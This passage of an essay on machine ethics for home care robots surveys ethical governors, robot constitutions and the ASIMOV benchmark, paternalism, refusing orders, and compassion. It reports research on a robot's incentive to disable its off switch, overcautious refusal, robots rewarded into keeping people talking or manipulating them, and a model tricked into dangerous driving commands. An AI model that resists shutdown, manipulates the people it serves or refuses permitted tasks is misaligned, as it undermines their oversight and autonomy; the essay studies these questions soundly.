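Winfield and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst later argued that the same machinery could be used for bad ends, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. They used a simple guessing game to show that a small change to the code could make a helpful robot compete with its human partner or mislead them. In someone's home, the change might be harder to notice. A company could give the robot a point for every minute the woman spends talking to it, and the robot would learn to keep her talking. Someone could also tamper with a robot's duties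 or written rules, but accurate predictions make a robot with a bad goal more effective at pursuing it.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" checks each action proposed by the robot's planning system before the robot carries it out. He named it after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner report testing a prototype on simulated military robots, in research funded by the US Army.

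Before the robot fires a weapon, the governor turns information from its sensors and its mission into simple statements, such as that the target is near a cultural landmark. It then checks the proposed attack in this order:

1. If the attack would break any prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, the governor blocks it.
2. If the attack breaks no prohibition, at least one rule of engagement must require it. Otherwise the governor blocks it.
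3. If the attack passes both checks, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position most likely to succeed with the least damage to civilians. If no option is proportionate, the robot doesn't fire.

In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it has permission to attack. The planning system orders an attack. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a protected cultural landmark. It then reports the reason to the planner and the human commander.

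A governor in the flat could contain the rule "never offer a second dose on the same evening". Once it had a record that she had taken the tablet, it would stop the robot from offering it again, whatever the planner calculated. But the rule fails if the record is wrong. Arkin and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their governor assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately. They acknowledged that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

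The method also suits weapons better than household help, because holding fire is usually the safer option, while stopping halfway through helping someone out of a chair is not. The governor could have the planner produce another plan, but that takes time. The laws of war also set out fairly clearly what soldiers must and must not do, while no comparable code covers what a robot should do when someone refuses a tablet. Arkin and colleagues thought healthcare would need a richer logic for reasoning about what a robot may do and ought to do.

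They added a second component that adjusts the robot's behaviour after a mistake, using a number they call guilt. They did not claim that the robot feels anything. In one simulated attack, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, although the robot had predicted no harm to either. The calculation was:

guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Before scaling, the two deaths contribute 2 points, exceeding the permitted number of civilian casualties contributes 50, and the excess damage to the building contributes 25. The scaling factor of 0.75 reflects how important the mission was. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At 100, it loses the use of them all until people have reviewed the mission.

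The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily to show that the system worked. Even so, the weights illustrate how easily a formula can contain a strange moral judgement, since two deaths that the robot had predicted and the mission allowed for would have added only 1.5 points. Removing a robot's permissions after a mistake is a more promising idea. A home robot that spilled hot tea could lose permission to carry hot drinks until someone had investigated the cause.

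Arkin and Jaeeun Shim later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Parkinson's can stiffen the facial muscles, so a caregiver may wrongly think a patient is bored or unfriendly. The robot monitors their conversation and steps in if either person breaks certain rules, for example by shouting. This governor checks what people do as well as what the robot does, and it prompts the robot to act, whereas the military version mostly stops it from acting.

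### Robot constitutions

For decades, engineers couldn't program Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. A foundation model can interpret English, so engineers can now give it a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that it must follow when it controls a robot. They add the rules to the start of each request to the model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted rules that would cover more everyday hazards than Asimov's. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated them in these steps:

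1. They took an image of a real home or office from a camera on a robot or a person.
2. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model invented several situations for the new image, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. It also wrote rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
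4. To combine the rules, a language model went through the list and added a rule only if it covered something new and didn't create an ethical conflict.

The third step includes several situations because the same instruction can be sensible in one and dangerous in another. A demolition robot might need to cut the leg off a table with a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the table shouldn't.

The researchers then used a language model to amend the rules. The model generates a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, changes the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

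They also used reports of 338,265 injury cases treated in American hospitals in 2023. A language model turned these reports into questions about everyday safety, such as whether a 68-year-old woman should stand on the edge of a chair to reach a shelf. The method can also produce rules from injury reports, but the robot constitutions the researchers tested came only from the images.

These questions and the image-based ones are part of the first ASIMOV benchmark, which Google DeepMind has followed with ASIMOV-2.0 and ASIMOV-Agentic. The first benchmark tests semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things and situations mean, such as serving peanuts to someone allergic to them. The model judges whether an instruction violates its constitution, and its score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements.

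Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution in two ways. One used an ordinary prompt. The other told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution strictly, to imitate a model that someone had tampered with. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by now, included these:

| Rules | Ordinary prompt | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
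| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Short "good person" rules, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The researchers' main result from 2025, the 84.3 per cent in the last row, is an average that includes the reversed-values test. With an ordinary prompt, the model scored only about 4 points higher with the same constitution than with no rules. Even that comparison slightly favours the constitution, because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, and picking the best score from so many probably makes that constitution look slightly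 better than it is.

Under the ordinary prompt, the constitution of 128 detailed rules did slightly worse than a short set of rules based on what a good person would do. The short set works as long as the model has a decent idea of what a good person does. The detailed rules were more useful when the model's values were reversed, presumably because "do not leave the stove on" requires less moral interpretation than "be good".

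Amendment raised the average score for the 32 rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, with about two-thirds of the improvement coming from the reversed-values test. But ten rounds of amendment made the Three Laws worse. Amendment also makes constitutions very long. The best one had almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3 per cent and seems a much better choice for a robot.

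The rules still leave the model a lot to decide. One of the generated constitutions has 18 rules, and several apply to the tablet. The robot should "always prioritize the safety and well-being of humans", which could mean pressing the woman to take the tablet, but it should also avoid causing distress and obtain consent before acting. It should report concerns "to the appropriate personnel", perhaps her doctor or daughter, but also respect her privacy. The rules don't settle which of these requirements matters most, so two models with the same constitution could treat her differently.

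Models can also take a rule too literally. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The researchers considered the banana objection a failure of common sense, but on the egg they pointed out that people disagree about using animals for food.

A constitution can also work like Arkin's governor if a second model uses it to check the first model's commands. Sermanet and colleagues tested this on seven driving situations in which attackers had already tricked the first model into giving a dangerous command. With some constitutions, the second model caught every dangerous command. It also caught them all without a constitution when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. Seven situations are too few to rank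 the methods, but the results suggest that a separate check can be useful even without a constitution. Sermanet and colleagues did not build the full secure system they recommend, and did not intend their constitutions for uses that need safety guarantees.

### Learning reasons from corrections

A constitution stays the same until someone edits it. Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), describes a machine that learns new moral rules when someone criticises what it did.

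In reinforcement learning, engineers often try to teach ethical behaviour by adding rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. Dargasz keeps moral reasons separate from the reward for completing a task. Her example is a simulated delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot has a reason not to push off anyone standing on the bridge and a reason to rescue anyone in the water. Each rule holds by default, but the robot can learn which takes priority when it can't follow both.

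The robot works out its obligations before it moves, and different components then make it meet them. A shield blocks movements that would push someone off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to carry out a rescue. If the robot drives past a drowning person because it has no rule about people in the water, a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the robot, tells it that it had a reason to stop. The robot adds the missing rule and applies it from then on.

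A robot in the flat could learn in a similar way. If it kept offering the tablet while the woman was crying, her carer could tell it that crying was a reason to wait, which is much easier than putting a number on her distress. But if the robot then learned from a case involving a heart drug, where missing a dose was dangerous, that preventing a missed dose takes priority over waiting, it might apply the same priority to a vitamin. Dargasz herself discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem. The Andersons' robot avoids treating the vitamin like the heart drug because it takes the amount of harm into account.

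The robot's reasoning can also be only as good as the judge's corrections. Dargasz suggests that a robot that has learned to put rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly if it pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. Many people would strongly disagree, especially since anyone who falls into this water will drown without help. Her prototype showed promise in her first tests, but these used small simulated worlds and a simple program as the moral judge.

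### How the methods compare

Suppose the woman asks the robot to put her tablet in her visiting brother's tea. The designers of a medication reminder are unlikely to have planned for this. The Andersons' robot would consider only what happens to her if she misses the dose, because its duties concern only the patient. Winfield's would detect the danger only if its simulator included the effects of drugs on other people, and a governor would allow the action unless someone had written a rule against it. A foundation model would probably identify the problem even without a rule about tea, which is its great advantage in a home, but its mistakes are harder to anticipate, as with the banana.

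The methods that are reliable in narrow situations are also the quickest. Comparing a few duty levels or checking a list of prohibitions takes almost no time. Simulation gets slow when the robot looks several steps ahead. With 20 possible actions and five possible human reactions to each, three steps produce a million possible futures. A large model with a constitution the length of a novel would struggle to check decisions at the rate Parada describes, roughly one a second. It could check the overall plan, while simpler limits governed the movement of the robot's arm.

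An explanation is most useful if it shows what caused the action. The Andersons can trace a decision to part of a principle, and from there to the cases behind that principle. Arkin's governor can report the exact prohibition that blocked an attack. Winfield called his own robot an "ethical zombie" because it can't justify its decisions afterwards, although an engineer could presumably inspect its simulations. Gemini names a rule and gives a reason, which is the easiest explanation for an ordinary person to understand. But it is weaker evidence of the cause than the governor's report, because the rule Gemini names may not have produced its answer.

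These differences suggest combining the methods. A foundation model could interpret the situation and propose a plan, and a small governor could enforce a few firm limits, such as the maximum dose. The robot could use simulation to predict physical dangers like the kettle. The model would still mostly decide what to do about the tablet, because firm limits can't determine how much a refusal should count.

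Every method also depends on someone's values. In the Andersons' system, the values come from ethicists and the doctor who enters the numbers, and in Arkin's, from governments and military commanders. Google DeepMind's rules came from a language model trained on human writing, and the team then compared them with the judgements of human voters. The researchers don't recommend one constitution for everyone, because laws and cultures differ, and they want people to review and edit the rules before using them.

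Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should control a machine's ethical settings. In the flat, giving users control could mean that the daughter who set up the robot chooses the settings, rather than the woman who lives with it.

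## When the robot and the person disagree

A robot and the person it helps can disagree in two ways. The person can refuse something the robot has reason to offer, such as an evening pill, or order it to do something that would hurt them or someone else. In both cases the robot can hold back, by not giving the pill or not carrying out the order. This is often right, but sometimes it leaves the person in pain or in danger.

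### When she refuses help

There is a case for accepting her refusal even if she is wrong, because the tablet goes into her body and she will live with the dizziness it causes or the stroke it might have prevented. Adults often refuse medicine for poor reasons, and they aren't normally forced to take it. She may also know something the robot doesn't, such as how sick yesterday's tablet made her feel. If the robot forced her to take the tablet and was wrong, she would have swallowed a drug she didn't need and would be living with a machine that frightens her.

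Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Philosophers usually distinguish a hard form, which overrides choices people make knowingly and freely, from a soft form, which applies only when someone lacks an important fact or can't reason about the choice at the time. John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism towards competent adults, but he thought it acceptable to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the woman refuses her tablet because she thinks it is rat poison, she is in a similar position, since she wants to avoid being poisoned and the tablet isn't poison.

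Mild memory loss doesn't by itself put her in that position. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. The law presumes that adults can do this unless someone shows they can't, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show that. Someone who retains the information only briefly may still be able to decide, so the woman could validly refuse at eight o'clock and forget the conversation by nine.

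A robot would apply this test badly. If it asked her what the tablet is for, she might answer poorly because she is crying or dislikes being quizzed by a machine. If its designers reward it for every dose she takes, it will also tend to judge that she lacks capacity whenever she refuses. The safest paternalism for a robot is therefore very limited. It can slow things down and call someone, but a person should decide whether to override her, and the robot should never put a tablet in her mouth.

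Between accepting the refusal and using force, the robot has several options:

1. It can wait until she has stopped crying, if the drug allows a delay.
2. It can explain once what the tablet is for and ask what is wrong with it.
3. It can remind her later, up to a limit that someone set in advance.
4. It can tell her that it is going to contact the nurse, and then pass on her reasons along with the refusal.

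Each step intrudes on her more than the one before. The robot should go straight to the fourth if she has chest pain or has suddenly become much more confused than usual, since either could be an emergency. Otherwise, calling the nurse takes away some of her privacy. She and her doctor could agree in advance, while she is calm, which refusals the robot should report, so that it doesn't have to decide when she is upset.

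### How people judge a robot that uses force

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, studied what people think of a nurse who goes further than this. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor has ordered the nurse to make sure a patient takes medicine, but the patient refuses. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine would help but isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, then either medicates the patient by force or accepts the refusal.

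Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's action on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores being more favorable. The table shows how much lower forced medication scored when the nurse was a robot.

| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | Robot's score below the human's |
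|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, Finland | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| Library in Helsinki | 268 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 |

When the nurse accepted the refusal, people usually judged robots and humans about equally, so a general dislike of robot nurses doesn't explain the gap. Describing the robot as skilled didn't remove the gap. Participants preferred that an incompetent human nurse follow the doctor's order, perhaps because they trusted the doctor's judgement more, but they didn't show the same preference for an incompetent robot.

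In every version, accepting the refusal also meant disobeying the doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore can't show whether people value the patient's autonomy or simply like robots that question orders. In earlier work by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a military robot less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike, which gives the second explanation some support.

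The experiments also don't show how people would judge force if the patient would certainly die without the medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's views of a care robot depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot used force or only repeated its request.

The participants' average age ranged from 29 to 42 across the experiments, so most were probably far from needing this kind of care. To hear from older people, the researchers interviewed 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, and read them the version in which a robot uses force. The most common reactions were aversion, fear and unpleasantness. Many residents thought so much about the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

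The few who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they "would get used to anything". This is a reason to be cautious about how a robot interprets a lack of protest, since someone who has already lost much of her independence may put up with treatment she hates.

The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others preferred a human because they could ask the nurse to explain or to check with the doctor. The interviews took place in 2017 and 2018. A robot with a current language model could give an explanation, but that would be little comfort to a patient if nothing she said in reply could change what the robot did next.

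### Refusing an order

On another evening, the woman takes her tablet at eight, forgets, and at ten orders the robot to bring her another. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now, given its other goals.
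4. Role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. Permissibility: doing it breaks no ethical or social principle.

Her request for a second tablet fails only the last condition. The robot knows where the pill box is, can carry it, has nothing more urgent to do and normally fetches what she asks for, but a double dose might harm her.

Briggs and Scheutz programmed a Nao robot to reason in roughly this way. In one demonstration near an edge, the robot sat down and stood up when a person told it to, and then the person told it to walk forward. The robot had a walking program, was obliged to obey this person and had no record of any danger, so it accepted the goal. The walking program then checked the robot's sonar, found no surface ahead and stopped. The robot replied that it couldn't walk forward because there was no support ahead.

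When the person repeated the order, the robot had already recorded that there was no surface ahead, and its rules linked walking off an edge to possible harm. Anything that might harm someone, including the robot, counted as unsafe, and the robot did not have to do unsafe things. It therefore rejected the goal without checking its sonar again and objected that walking forward was unsafe. When the person promised to catch it, the robot treated the promise as an exception to the rule about harm. The person gave the order a third time, and the robot walked forward.

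The ending shows a weakness, because the robot relied on a promise it couldn't check. The woman might say, and sincerely believe, that her doctor allows two tablets. For medicine, the robot should look for the exception in her care plan or ask the pharmacist.

The rule about harm is also too broad for a kitchen, because a robot that refused every order that might hurt someone would never carry hot tea. These rules also make the robot refuse whenever it is allowed to, whereas a human carer may pour someone a fourth glass of wine even when free to refuse. Briggs and Scheutz presented this as initial work and had not yet tested it systematically with people.

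Their fourth condition depends on who is speaking. In their system, a supervisor can give ordinary orders, but some orders are reserved for an administrator. A later paper, *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022), describes robots that check whether the speaker has authority and give their reasons when they refuse. This would help if a stranger at the door told the robot to hand over the pill box. But if the daughter is the administrator, her orders could override her mother's.

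One case in an informal Robohub poll with 325 responses was a man recovering from a stroke who orders his care robot to bring him junk food against his doctor's advice. People's answers depended considerably on who owned the robot. But ownership seems a poor guide to what he may eat, since a daughter who paid for her father's fridge wouldn't get to choose his dinner.

Refusing can also cause harm. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a largely immobile patient who wakes in terrible pain and asks her robot for pain medicine. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving her any, but the connection is down. It knows the medicine would be safe in this case, so it must either break the rule or let her suffer needlessly. Scheutz thinks a human carer's decision would depend partly on how bad the pain was and whether the carer could justify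 breaking the rule afterwards. Some of these cases are avoidable. For example, a doctor could approve one emergency dose in advance.

The wording of a refusal affects how people take it. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked people to rate a robot's possible responses to unsafe orders, such as lifting a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants rated the response safest and most trustworthy when the robot refused but offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. They rated it most empathic when the robot said it was worried, though a robot may not feel worry. When asked for the second tablet, the robot could say, "You had one at eight, so I can't bring another tonight. Does something hurt? I can ring the pharmacist."

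Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse. Blocking high-risk actions outright, much as Arkin's governor does, stopped the robots from obeying unsafe commands. But methods that made the robots safer also tended to make them overcautious, and such a robot in the flat might refuse to bring a hot-water bottle.

### The off-switch game

The robot may be wrong, so the person needs a way to stop it. A robot pursuing a goal may have a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a robot would do better not to disable its off switch.

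In the game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can switch itself off, act without giving her a chance to stop it, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her decision.

Suppose the robot is considering clearing the letters off her table. There is a 0.6 chance that she would like this, which is worth +10. There is a 0.4 chance that she has laid the letters out to remind herself of things, in which case clearing them is worth −20. If she always judges correctly, the robot's options are worth:

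- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- telling her and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she lets the robot go ahead only when the plan is good for her. If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Waiting has a positive value as long as her error rate, e, is below about 0.43. At an error rate of 10 per cent, waiting is worth 4.6. If she decided by tossing a coin, it would be worth −1, and the robot should leave the letters where they are.

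That outcome is harmless, but a more confident robot is more dangerous. If it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that she would like a clear table, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so it should wait only if e, her error rate, is below about 18 per cent. If it is certain that she would like it, even a tiny chance that she will wrongly say no makes acting at once the better choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when people aren't fully rational, a robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone.

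Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an error rate that falls as the stakes rise, rather than a fixed one. With one setting of their formula, the woman would wrongly stop the helpful action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the harmful one only 12 per cent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 3.4. A falling error rate may be reasonable for someone who concentrates harder on important decisions, but the woman has memory loss, and the danger of forgetting that the kettle has just boiled won't necessarily help her remember it.

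The researchers say that when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They say this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning. The woman in the flat should have a stop button even on her bad evenings, because the calculation for removing it would use the robot's own estimates, and she needs the button most when those estimates are wrong.

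Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn what the person wanted only from her decision about the switch. A robot with another source of that information might disable the switch, consult the source and then decide for itself.

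The original game also leaves out differences between what the robot and the person know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each has only some of the relevant information, and the robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. The robot always defers to someone better informed and never to someone less informed. In the flat, who is better informed depends on the question. The robot may have seen her take the tablet at eight, while she knows whether the tablet makes her feel sick. The robot should at least tell her what it saw before asking her to decide.

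### When obedience costs her something

A robot that always obeys a person will repeat her mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared such a robot with one that learns what a person wants from all her orders so far, then does whatever best fits those wants. They proved that if the learning robot's assumptions about her are correct, the best such robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better unless she always orders what is best for her. Its advantage is eventually larger when she makes many mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less reliable evidence.

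Suppose the woman asks for two cups of tea every evening and drinks one, perhaps because she pours the other for her husband, who died some years ago. A robot that considers only thirst, temperature and waste would conclude that the second cup is a mistake and stop bringing it. Her orders would look irrational to the robot because its model leaves out what the cup means to her.

In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. An engineer who is unsure whether something matters to people should therefore include it in the model.

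The researchers also gave the robot a way to detect that its model of the person's wants is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each would make sense if it were the only one given. Almost any single order should make sense under some set of wants, so if several don't, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

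That advice works for low-stakes requests like tea. But the simulated people in these tests had fixed wants and made random mistakes, whereas someone with memory loss may make the same mistake every evening. Mistakenly taking a second heart tablet could also do more harm than getting unwanted tea for years. A home robot should probably follow most odd orders but have a few firm limits for dangerous ones.

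### When persuasion becomes manipulation

The robot can also try to change her mind. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2017) cites work by Li which found that people were more persuaded by robots in the room than by robots on a screen. If this holds in homes, a robot standing beside her chair with a tablet puts more pressure on her than a phone message with the same words would.

A robot persuades someone by giving her reasons to weigh for herself, and manipulates her by bypassing her judgement. One test is whether the attempt would still work if she knew exactly what the robot was doing and why. Arnold and Scheutz describe a vehicle that automatically avoids obstacles while child patients learn to steer it. It sometimes stops a child from going where they want, but a child who understood this could use it just as well.

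They contrast this openness with cases where the purpose is less clear. In one invented scenario, a home robot plays its manufacturer's jingle when someone touches it and looks happy. A user who realised that the company was trying to link its brand with affection might well find the jingle irritating.

"This one helps prevent strokes, and you've missed two this week" passes the test if it is true. "Your daughter will be so upset" is harder to judge. It might be true and might work even if the woman saw what the robot was doing, but it uses her love for her daughter to settle a question about her own health. If the daughter has asked the robot to press the point, the robot should at least tell the woman about the request. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a care robot works for the person in front of it, the relatives or medical provider who bought it, or the wider community. The woman needs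 to know which in order to judge the robot's advice properly.

Memory loss makes it very easy to manipulate someone by asking repeatedly. Suppose she has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing each time the robot offers the tablet, and forgets each offer before the next. If the robot asks up to ten times, the chance that she agrees at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Every request could be polite and honest, but together they would turn a fairly firm refusal into a yes. A limit on reminders prevents this, as long as the robot counts the refusals she has forgotten.

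The timing of an offer matters too. If she takes her tablets more happily after tea, the robot can wait until then and tell her why. If it has learned that she stops arguing when she is exhausted, it shouldn't wait until then to offer them.

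## What compassion requires and whether a machine can have it

Suppose the robot handles the woman's crying well. It puts the tablet away, lowers its arm, stays where she can see it and offers to ring her daughter. A person who did this would seem compassionate. Whether the robot is compassionate depends on what compassion is and how much of it has to happen inside the helper.

In 2016 the psychologist Clara Strauss and her colleagues reviewed existing definitions and found five elements of compassion. Graves and Compson (2024), in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being*, apply them to machines:

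1. recognising suffering
2. understanding that suffering is common to all human beings
3. feeling for the person who suffers
4. tolerating the uncomfortable feelings that this brings
5. acting to relieve the suffering, or being motivated to

### Which elements a machine could have

Software that detects emotions gives machines a start on the first element, but Graves and Compson expect that going from detecting distress to recognising suffering will take much more work. They define suffering as the unpleasant or anguished experience of losing some part of oneself, or of facing that loss. The woman may be crying because she can no longer manage her own pills. The robot couldn't tell that from a sore hip by looking at her face, so it would need to know something about her life. A planner model that had talked with her for months might sometimes be able to tell the difference.

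A language model can easily state that everyone suffers. For Graves and Compson, the practical purpose of this second element is to stop a machine from relieving one person's suffering by greatly increasing someone else's. A robot could respect that limit, for example by not waking the daughter for the fifth time in a night. But for people, understanding that suffering is universal usually includes the thought "this could happen to me". The robot will never be widowed, so it can know such suffering only as a fact about others.

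The fourth element seems not to apply to a robot that feels no discomfort. This could even be an advantage, since Graves and Compson report that healthcare workers often become less compassionate the longer they work, perhaps because of burnout. But a robot can fail in a similar way if its designers penalise it whenever the person is upset, as in one of the dementia-care systems described earlier. If a woman is crying about her husband, the robot may try to stop her as fast as possible by changing the subject or switching on the television, even if she needs to cry for ten minutes and would be better off with a companion who let her.

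Graves and Compson cite research that breaks a motive into two processes, detecting a relevant signal and responding to it suitably. A robot can do both, but so can a fire sprinkler, so a more informative test is how flexibly the robot pursues its aim. If the daughter doesn't answer, it could try the neighbour, and if its presence is making things worse, it could leave the room. A robot with a good planner model might do well on this test, so the fifth element seems achievable, at least as a description of behaviour.

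People disagree most about the remaining element, feeling for the person. A nurse can be moved by a patient's grief without grieving herself, so feeling for someone doesn't require sharing their feeling. Nor is feeling enough for compassion. Buddhist writers call pity the "near enemy" of compassion because it looks similar but centres on the observer's own feelings. A visitor who gets so upset by the woman's tears that she has to comfort him feels a lot but doesn't help her much.

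### Care as a practice

Care is easier for a machine than compassion, because it doesn't depend on what the carer feels. The political theorist Joan Tronto divided it into four phases and matched each with a quality that a good carer needs:

| Phase | Quality | In the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness | Noticing that the woman is crying |
| Taking care of | Responsibility | Accepting that someone must help, and making sure it happens |
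| Care-giving | Competence | Helping her well |
| Care-receiving | Responsiveness | Checking how she reacts, and adjusting |

Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, think a robot could have three of these qualities, but find the fourth, responsibility, harder. Being responsible seems to require that others can sanction you when you fail, and a sanction may mean little to something with no concern for its own existence. They suggest dropping this requirement and asking only that the robot behave predictably enough for people to expect its care to continue. That gives up too much, because if the robot hands over the wrong pill, the woman needs someone who must explain the mistake and put it right. A nurse or the manufacturer can take on this responsibility and leave the other three qualities partly to the robot.

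The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has a more demanding standard. John Danaher, in an essay for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, summarises his ten features of good care:

- It aims to restore, maintain or improve health.
- It follows bioethical principles and professional codes.
- It involves a significant amount of human contact.
- It attends to emotions and relationships as well as the body.
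- It involves family and friends as well as professionals.
- The carer finds it meaningful at least some of the time.
- It draws on practical skill as well as factual knowledge.
- The organisation doesn't divide the work so finely that the other features become impossible.
- Money isn't the only or main consideration.
- The person who receives care accepts some vulnerability and dependence.

The argument against care robots is that good care requires all ten features and widespread use of robots would make some of them impossible, so robots are contrary to good care. Danaher points out that robots needn't affect several of the features, such as professional codes. Requiring human contact also rules robots out from the start, without explaining what is wrong with them. He thinks the real dispute is over emotions, loved ones, meaning and skill.

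Coeckelbergh accepts that a robot can support good care as a tool. He objects when it appears to take over the carer's role, because people will then expect things from it that it can't give. Danaher answers that robots may often add to human care without replacing it. Whether they do depends on how people use the time the robot saves. If the robot sorts the pills so that the daughter can spend her visit talking, her mother's care improves in several of the ten features. But her mother's care loses those features if the daughter stops visiting because the robot is there, even if the robot is gentle.

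Coeckelbergh also fears that robots will extend the assembly-line thinking that already treats care as a product and patients as objects. Danaher replies that machines could free care workers from being treated like cogs, but he admits that this would help the workers and not necessarily the patients.

### Whether compassion needs feeling

The simplest argument against machine compassion goes like this:

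1. Compassion includes feeling for someone who suffers.
2. Only something with conscious experience can feel.
3. Robots have no conscious experience.
4. Therefore, robots have no compassion.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader argument of this kind, comparing algorithms to moral zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Véliz says algorithms can similarly act as if they were moral agents, although they feel neither pleasure nor pain. She argues that without such feelings a machine can't value anything or understand what it means to hurt someone, so it can't be morally accountable for what it does. Her argument wouldn't apply to Moor's full ethical agents, which are conscious.

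The third premise is very plausible for current robots, though nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Danaher sees no reason in principle why a robot couldn't have an inner life, and the argument wouldn't apply to a robot that had one.

Graves and Compson consider rejecting the first premise, at least for machines, by treating the motive to help as more fundamental than the feeling. This conflicts with how people ordinarily use the word "compassion". They might hesitate to say that a nurse who is too tired to feel anything is showing compassion, however good her care is. They might still call her a compassionate person because she usually feels for her patients, but that reason doesn't apply to a robot that never feels anything.

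### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument in a paper about autonomous weapons. They imagined a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. Something is morally wrong with what he does, even if he only attacks legitimate targets. They argued that a machine can't act for the right reasons either, because it can't act for reasons at all.

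A milder example is a nephew who comforts the woman because he wants her to leave him the flat. He may say exactly what she needs to hear, but he isn't being compassionate. Applied to the robot, the argument is:

1. A compassionate act is one that someone does because another person is suffering.
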